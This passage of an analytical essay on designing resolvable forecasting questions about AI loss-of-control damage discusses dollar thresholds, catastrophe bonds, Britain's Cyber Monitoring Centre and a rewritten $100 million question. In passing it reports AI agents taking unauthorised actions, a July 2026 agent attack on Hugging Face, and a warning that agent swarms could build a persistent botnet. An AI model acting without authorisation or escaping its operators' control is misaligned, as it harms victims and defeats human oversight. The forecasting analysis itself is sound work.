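| AI Security Institute tests | None; no harm found | |

Costs may still emerge, because some incidents took months to come to light. OpenAI told Australia about a breach 84 days after it happened, according to *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a TechRadar opinion article by an executive at the security company Mitiga. With the same delay, the victim of an attack on 1 November would hear about it on 24 January, after the close of a question that required public documentation by the end of December.

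Large losses can also occur without any loss of control. In November 2026, disruptions hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines and the US aviation regulator, and the homeland security secretary repeated a contact's suggestion that superintelligence might be responsible. International Business Times UK reported that investigations pointed instead to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity. A forecasting question therefore still needs a test of what caused the damage, and a dollar threshold does not make that test easier to apply.

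### What a dollar threshold does well

A question about whether any AI loss-of-control incident would happen in 2026, with no minimum damage, would have been useless because it would have been settled on almost any day. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, according to Hindustan Times. A $100 million threshold excludes nearly all of these incidents, and probably every one whose cost is known.

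Incident counts may be no more reliable than damage estimates. Between July and October, four AI companies disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions by agents during training or testing, while the Mitiga executive counted more than 80. The think tank's count for a single month was higher still. The three counts cover different kinds of incident, just as damage figures cover different kinds of loss. A company can also keep quiet about an agent that misbehaved without harming anyone, but it would struggle to hide a shutdown that cost its customers $1 billion.

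Dollar thresholds also match what many users of forecasts want to know. A lawmaker deciding whether to require safety tests has reason to care more about a hospital forced to stop working than about an agent that wrote to the wrong person. Insurers have to price risks in money, and Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models pays at most $50 million, according to a Hindustan Times article on AI insurance. Knowing that an event passed $100 million in damage is useful to insurers even if people disagree about what "control" means.

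A common unit also makes attacks easier to compare. Even if the investigation of the Hugging Face attack cost $15 million, that is less than 1/600 of the headline figure for NotPetya. This is a good reason not to call the attack a disaster on NotPetya's scale, however alarming the agents' behaviour was.

The comparison is less useful for judging how much damage similar behaviour might do next. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet within six to twelve months and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, according to International Business Times UK. His forecast may be wrong, and he did not derive it from the cost of the July attack. But if he is right, a question with a $100 million damage threshold could resolve no one year and yes the next without any change in how well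 developers controlled their agents.

Lower thresholds would include more of the early cases. Damage from the Hugging Face attack exceeds $1 million on any of the estimates for the investigation, if the criteria count investigation costs and treat diverted computing as a loss. It exceeds $10 million only if OpenAI used enough of the newer chips or Hugging Face's own costs make up the difference.

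## How to write a damage threshold that can be resolved

Insurers and investors already sign contracts that pay out according to a damage figure, and both sides have to accept the result. In a catastrophe bond, for example, investors put up money and earn interest on it, and an insurer keeps some or all of the money if a catastrophe of a specified kind and size happens. Some bonds measure size by the industry loss, which is the combined insured loss of all the insurers the event affected.

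Each contract names a reporting agent, such as PCS in the United States or PERILS in Switzerland, to estimate that loss. It also defines the event by type, place and period, and sets a schedule for re-estimating the loss and a date after which new estimates no longer count. Suppose a bond pays out if a storm costs insurers at least $2 billion. The agent estimates $1.7 billion after six weeks and $2.1 billion after a year, and the contract makes the one-year estimate final, so the insurer keeps the money. The payment stands even if the true loss later turns out to be $1.9 billion, because the two sides agreed to use the agent's estimate.

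In return, the insurer takes the risk that a storm could cause it heavy losses while costing the industry little. Insurers call this mismatch basis risk. A forecasting question that resolves on a named estimator's figure has the same weakness, because the figure can differ from the actual damage. An industry loss figure also leaves out uninsured losses, so it would include only $75 million of Alder Components' $120 million loss.

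### Britain's Cyber Monitoring Centre

The Cyber Monitoring Centre does a similar job for cyberattacks in Britain, but it also estimates uninsured losses. The non-profit company began work in February 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre plans expansion in US* (2026). One of its aims is to give cyber insurers a shared definition of a systemic event, as SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre* explains.

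The Cyber Monitoring Centre assesses events that cost more than £100 million, affect several organisations and leave enough data, according to Computer Weekly. WiredGov's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* lists four stages: an initial review, data collection, modelling and categorisation. Ideally, they take no more than 30 days from detection. The centre rates the event from 0 to 5, on a scale modelled on those for hurricanes and earthquakes, and publishes a report.

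It categorised two events in 2025 and does not appear to have categorised any in 2026. The dollar amounts are conversions by Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Cyber Monitoring Centre Sets Its Sights on US Expansion* (2026):

| Event | Category | Central estimate | Range | Range in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks & Spencer and the Co-op, April 2025 | 2 | £355 million | £270 million to £440 million | $360 million to $587 million |
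| Jaguar Land Rover, August 2025 | 3 | £1.9 billion | £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion | $2.1 billion to $2.8 billion |

The centre treated the attacks on M&S and Co-op as one event. One group had claimed responsibility, according to National Technology News' *Cyber attacks on M&S and Co-op classified as Category 2 Systemic Event*. This grouping could change how a question that counts only single events resolves. If each retailer accounted for half of the central estimate, each loss would be about $237 million, so a question with a $300 million threshold would resolve yes only if the two attacks counted as one event. Harrods was also a target that spring (Leiserson 2025, *A Category Three Cyber Hurricane*), but the estimate covers only M&S and Co-op.

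The Cyber Monitoring Centre's category for an attack depends on both the financial loss and the number of organisations affected. The Jaguar Land Rover attack met the criteria for Category 3 with a loss between £1 billion and £5 billion and more than 2,700 UK organisations materially affected (Cyber Monitoring Centre, 2025). A question about damage should therefore use the centre's loss estimate rather than its category.

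### An estimate that was partly a forecast

According to Computer Weekly, four to six people, led by two actuaries, worked full time for more than a month on the Jaguar Land Rover estimate. A committee of five experts then tested the result in a half-day workshop. The carmaker was unable to comment, so the team relied on public data and conversations with the company's suppliers. The centre acknowledged that some of what it heard was anecdotal. Still, no comparable amount of work is known to have gone into the $110 million figure for the Dyn attack.

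The Cyber Monitoring Centre published enough of its assumptions for an outsider to test them. Production stopped for about five weeks, and each week cost the carmaker's UK manufacturing £108 million in lost profit and fixed costs, or £540 million altogether. The centre assumed that output would then rise in a straight line from 8 October to full production in early January. On average, half of the usual output would be missing over those roughly 12.5 weeks, adding about £675 million. These sums leave out the extra shifts the centre expected later, but it said those had little effect on the total.

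The centre used information available on 17 October, only nine days into the recovery, so about 45% of the carmaker's £1.2 billion interruption loss was still a forecast. If full production returned four weeks later than assumed, the carmaker alone would lose another £216 million, which is more than the £200 million between the central estimate and the top of the range. The centre warned that delays could increase the loss.

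A resolver should use the latest damage estimate available on a date fixed in advance. A first estimate after about two months is useful to insurers and ministers, who can't wait for the final accounts, but a resolver can wait for a later one.

### An estimator and a list of losses

If the question names an estimator, resolvers don't have to choose between conflicting sources, as they would for Merck's losses. The estimator may publish nothing, so the question also needs fallback sources. The writer should rank these and have resolvers use the first one available. Then a new estimate from a lower-ranked source can't change a no to a yes, as it could if any credible figure were enough.

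The Cyber Monitoring Centre only assesses incidents that cost at least £100 million, or about $133 million at the exchange rate in the table. An incident that cost $120 million would therefore pass a $100 million threshold but be too small for the centre to assess. A question writer can raise the threshold to, say, $200 million, or keep it at $100 million and accept that the closest cases will resolve through the fallback.

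A list of the losses that count would have prevented many of the disagreements over the four malware outbreaks. But the more exactly a writer defines damage, the less likely anyone is to publish a total that fits the definition. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, which estimated that the Jaguar Land Rover hack cost £1.9 billion, uses six cost metrics, including business interruption, recovery costs and supply-chain losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *JLR Hack UK's Costliest Ever, Hitting Economy with £1.9bn Loss*. Its total includes losses to suppliers and dealers, so it could not resolve a question that counted only direct loss. The writer should adopt the estimator's definition unless the distinction matters to the people who will use the forecast.

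### A late date and a margin around the threshold

A resolution date 18 months after the end of the year would have been late enough for NotPetya. By then FedEx had reported two quarters of losses and the White House's $10 billion figure was public. But a long wait delays forecasters' scores and traders' winnings. If a question about 2026 resolved that late, nobody could use the result in 2027 to judge the forecasts.

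Even a late estimate can be wrong, so the question writer can set a band around the threshold within which a single estimate isn't enough to resolve the question. For a $100 million threshold, the band might run from $50 million to $200 million. Suppose the true loss is $30 million and two-thirds of estimates fall within a factor of 3.2 of it, as in the earlier model. Without the band, a single estimate has a 15% chance of wrongly resolving the question as yes. The band lowers that chance to 5%, but the estimate has a 28% chance of landing inside the band, and then someone has to settle the question another way. If the true loss is exactly $100 million, the chance of landing inside the band is 45%.

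If the estimate falls inside the band, one option is to annul the question, which cancels all scores and bets. This takes little effort, but it changes what the forecast means. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an estimate above the band, a 10% chance of one inside it and an 85% chance of a lower estimate or no incident. If an estimate inside the band annuls the question, the right forecast is 5 divided by 90, or 5.6%, because only the remaining 90% of cases count. If a panel decides instead and says yes half the time, the right forecast is 10%. Annulment also removes the question from the record specifically in years when something fairly serious has happened.

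Asking the same question at $10 million, $100 million, $1 billion and $10 billion limits how many of the answers one disputed estimate can put in doubt. Estimates of Code Red's total damage run from $157 million to $5.2 billion, so only the $1 billion question is in doubt. Estimates for the Dyn attack run from $2.7 million to a couple of hundred million dollars, which leaves the $10 million and $100 million questions in doubt. The drawback is that each question gets fewer forecasters.

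### A panel to settle what the sources cannot

The forecaster Nuño Sempere and his co-authors suggest a "resolution council" for questions that can't be resolved any other way. Many questions in their *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list commissioned by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, refer to such a council's best estimate. One asks how much the Chinese government will spend on training AI models between 2024 and 2040. The government probably won't publish that sum, so the council would have to estimate it from the available evidence.

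If nobody has published a damage total, council members could estimate one by reading company accounts and removing double counting, and they could explain their reasoning. A rule that relies on "credible reports" doesn't provide for this. But council members need time and probably pay, and forecasters have to trust them. Forecasters would also be predicting the opinions of a few people, so it helps to name the members before forecasting starts.

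A council can't supply missing evidence. For a question about how much of the risk of an AI takeover comes from particular training runs, *AI safety forecasting questions* says that using a council seems to defeat the purpose, since its members might know no more than the forecasters. A council is more useful for estimating damage, because bills and accounts will exist after an incident even if no one has added them up.

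### The $100 million question rewritten

The original Manifold question has some rules worth keeping. It resolves no if people misused the AI system or if the system operated as designed, even if it did harm. A reply in the comments adds that any incident in 2026 counts, including one from before the market opened. One small gap is that the question resolves yes for damage over $100 million and no for damage under that amount, but has no rule for exactly $100 million.

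A new version could read as follows:

*Will an AI loss-of-control incident that starts in 2026 cause at least $100 million in damage?*

1. An incident counts if an AI system takes actions that neither its developer nor its operator authorised, and neither of them stops it within an hour of the first such action. It does not count if a person instructed the system to cause the harm. A human mistake, such as a badly configured test, does not disqualify it.
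2. The incident must start between 1 January and 31 December 2026, whether or not this question was open at the time. Actions by several copies of a system form one incident if the copies worked together.
3. Damage means the worldwide total, before insurance, of investigation, clean-up and repair (including staff time at normal wages), destroyed property and data, stolen money, and the lost profit and wasted fixed costs of interrupted business. Losses of the attacked organisations' customers and suppliers count. The resolver converts other currencies into US dollars at the average rate for the month in which the incident started.
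4. Damage excludes falls in share prices or company valuations, fines, legal settlements, new security measures, postponed research, sales that customers made later, deaths and injuries.
5. On 30 June 2028 the resolver takes the latest figure from the first of these sources that has one: (a) a worldwide total from the Cyber Monitoring Centre or a sister organisation; (b) a worldwide total that a government agency has published with an account of what it counted; (c) the sum of losses that victims have stated in company accounts or court documents, plus any national total from a source in (a) or (b), with no loss counted twice.
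6. A figure above $200 million resolves the question yes. A figure below $50 million from (a) or (b) resolves it no. A sum under (c) is only a minimum, so it can't resolve the question no.
7. If rule 6 does not settle the question, it resolves no unless someone has published an estimate of at least $50 million for the losses in rule 3. If someone has, a panel of three decides. Each member writes down a best estimate before seeing the others', and the question resolves yes if the middle estimate is at least $100 million.
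8. The question's author names the panel before forecasting opens. Members may not work for an AI developer or a victim, or bet on the question. They also settle disputes about rules 1 and 2, and they publish their reasons.

The one-hour limit in rule 1 is arbitrary, and it excludes an agent that does great harm in ten minutes before its operator switches it off. But two people applying the limit to the same logs would reach the same answer. Rule 7 uses a published estimate of $50 million only to decide whether the panel hears a case, so the panel doesn't have to examine every small incident.

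Under these rules, a question about the attack on Hugging Face would probably resolve no. Rule 4 excludes the $100 million in computing power that Delangue requested for future defence work, as well as any research that OpenAI postponed. That leaves the cost of the investigation, which is $15 million or less according to published estimates, and Hugging Face's own costs, which are unknown.

Because the damage question can resolve no despite a loss of control, its writer should also ask a question that doesn't involve a sum of money: *Will an AI system act without authorisation for more than 24 hours on computers that belong to neither its developer nor its operator, starting in 2027?* It would resolve yes if the developer, the operator, the owner of the computers or a government agency confirmed the incident in writing by 30 June 2029. The Hugging Face attack lasted from 11 to 13 July 2026,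 so the same question about that year would already resolve yes. The 24-hour minimum excludes most of the small incidents that happen every day. The test is simple, but it misses an AI system that escapes control inside its own developer's network, and it depends on someone admitting what happened.

### Dyn and NotPetya under the new rules

A question writer can test the damage rules on the older outbreaks by moving the question's dates back to cover each outbreak and assuming that an AI system caused it without authorisation.

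For the Dyn attack of October 2016, the resolver would look for figures on 30 June 2018. There was no monitoring centre and no government total, and the Justice Department did not publish Sony's figure of $2.7 million until 2020. The estimates from Dynatrace and DNS Made Easy are not on the list in rule 5 but are large enough to send the case to the panel under rule 7.

The panel would have good reason to resolve the question as no. Dynatrace's chief executive gave $110 million as a maximum for lost revenue and sales, whereas rule 3 counts lost profit and wasted fixed costs, and rule 4 excludes purchases that customers made later. A 10% deduction under those two rules would bring his maximum down to $99 million. DNS Made Easy's higher estimate would need to fall by about half to reach $100 million, which is plausible for shops that kept their unsold goods. Another panel could still disagree,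 but it would have to explain why customers made so few of the missed purchases later.

NotPetya is much easier to resolve against a $100 million threshold. FedEx told investors that the attack had cut its operating results by $300 million in one quarter, and that loss alone is above the band. The resolver therefore doesn't need the two larger estimates. The White House's "billions of dollars" fails rule 5(b) because officials didn't explain what they had counted, and the $10 billion assessment also fails because the public knows it only through a magazine.

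A $1 billion version of the question, with a band from $500 million to $2 billion, would be a closer call. The eight companies that Crosignani and colleagues studied reported $1.8 billion in costs, and adding Saint-Gobain's $384 million would bring the sum to almost $2.2 billion. But Merck's share includes $260 million in lost sales, and counting only the profit on those sales could bring the sum back below $2 billion, in which case the panel would decide. The panel would be unlikely to settle on less than $1 billion, since the sum leaves out Ukraine and every victim that reported nothing.

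The loss-of-control rule is harder than the damage rules to apply to NotPetya. If Williams was right that the makers intended the damage abroad, an AI system that carried out their plan would have been following instructions, so the question would resolve no even with $10 billion in damage.

### When nobody publishes a total

The new rules don't guarantee that anyone will estimate the damage. The Cyber Monitoring Centre assesses only events that affect several organisations, so it might publish nothing about an agent that emptied one bank's accounts. It also covers only Britain, so its Jaguar Land Rover estimate leaves out the carmaker's overseas operations and its foreign suppliers and dealers, although the attack halted production worldwide.

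The planned American counterpart is due to start in 2027, too late to assess most 2026 incidents as they happen. Once it is running, a resolver could add the British and American totals, provided each covers only losses in its own country. The sum would still be a minimum, because an AI system that shut down ports in Rotterdam and Singapore could cost billions of dollars without either centre recording most of the loss. Rule 5(c) therefore allows national totals to resolve the question as yes, but not as no. If most of the damage is in countries without such a centre and the victims don't publish their losses, the panel will have to make its own estimate from news reports.
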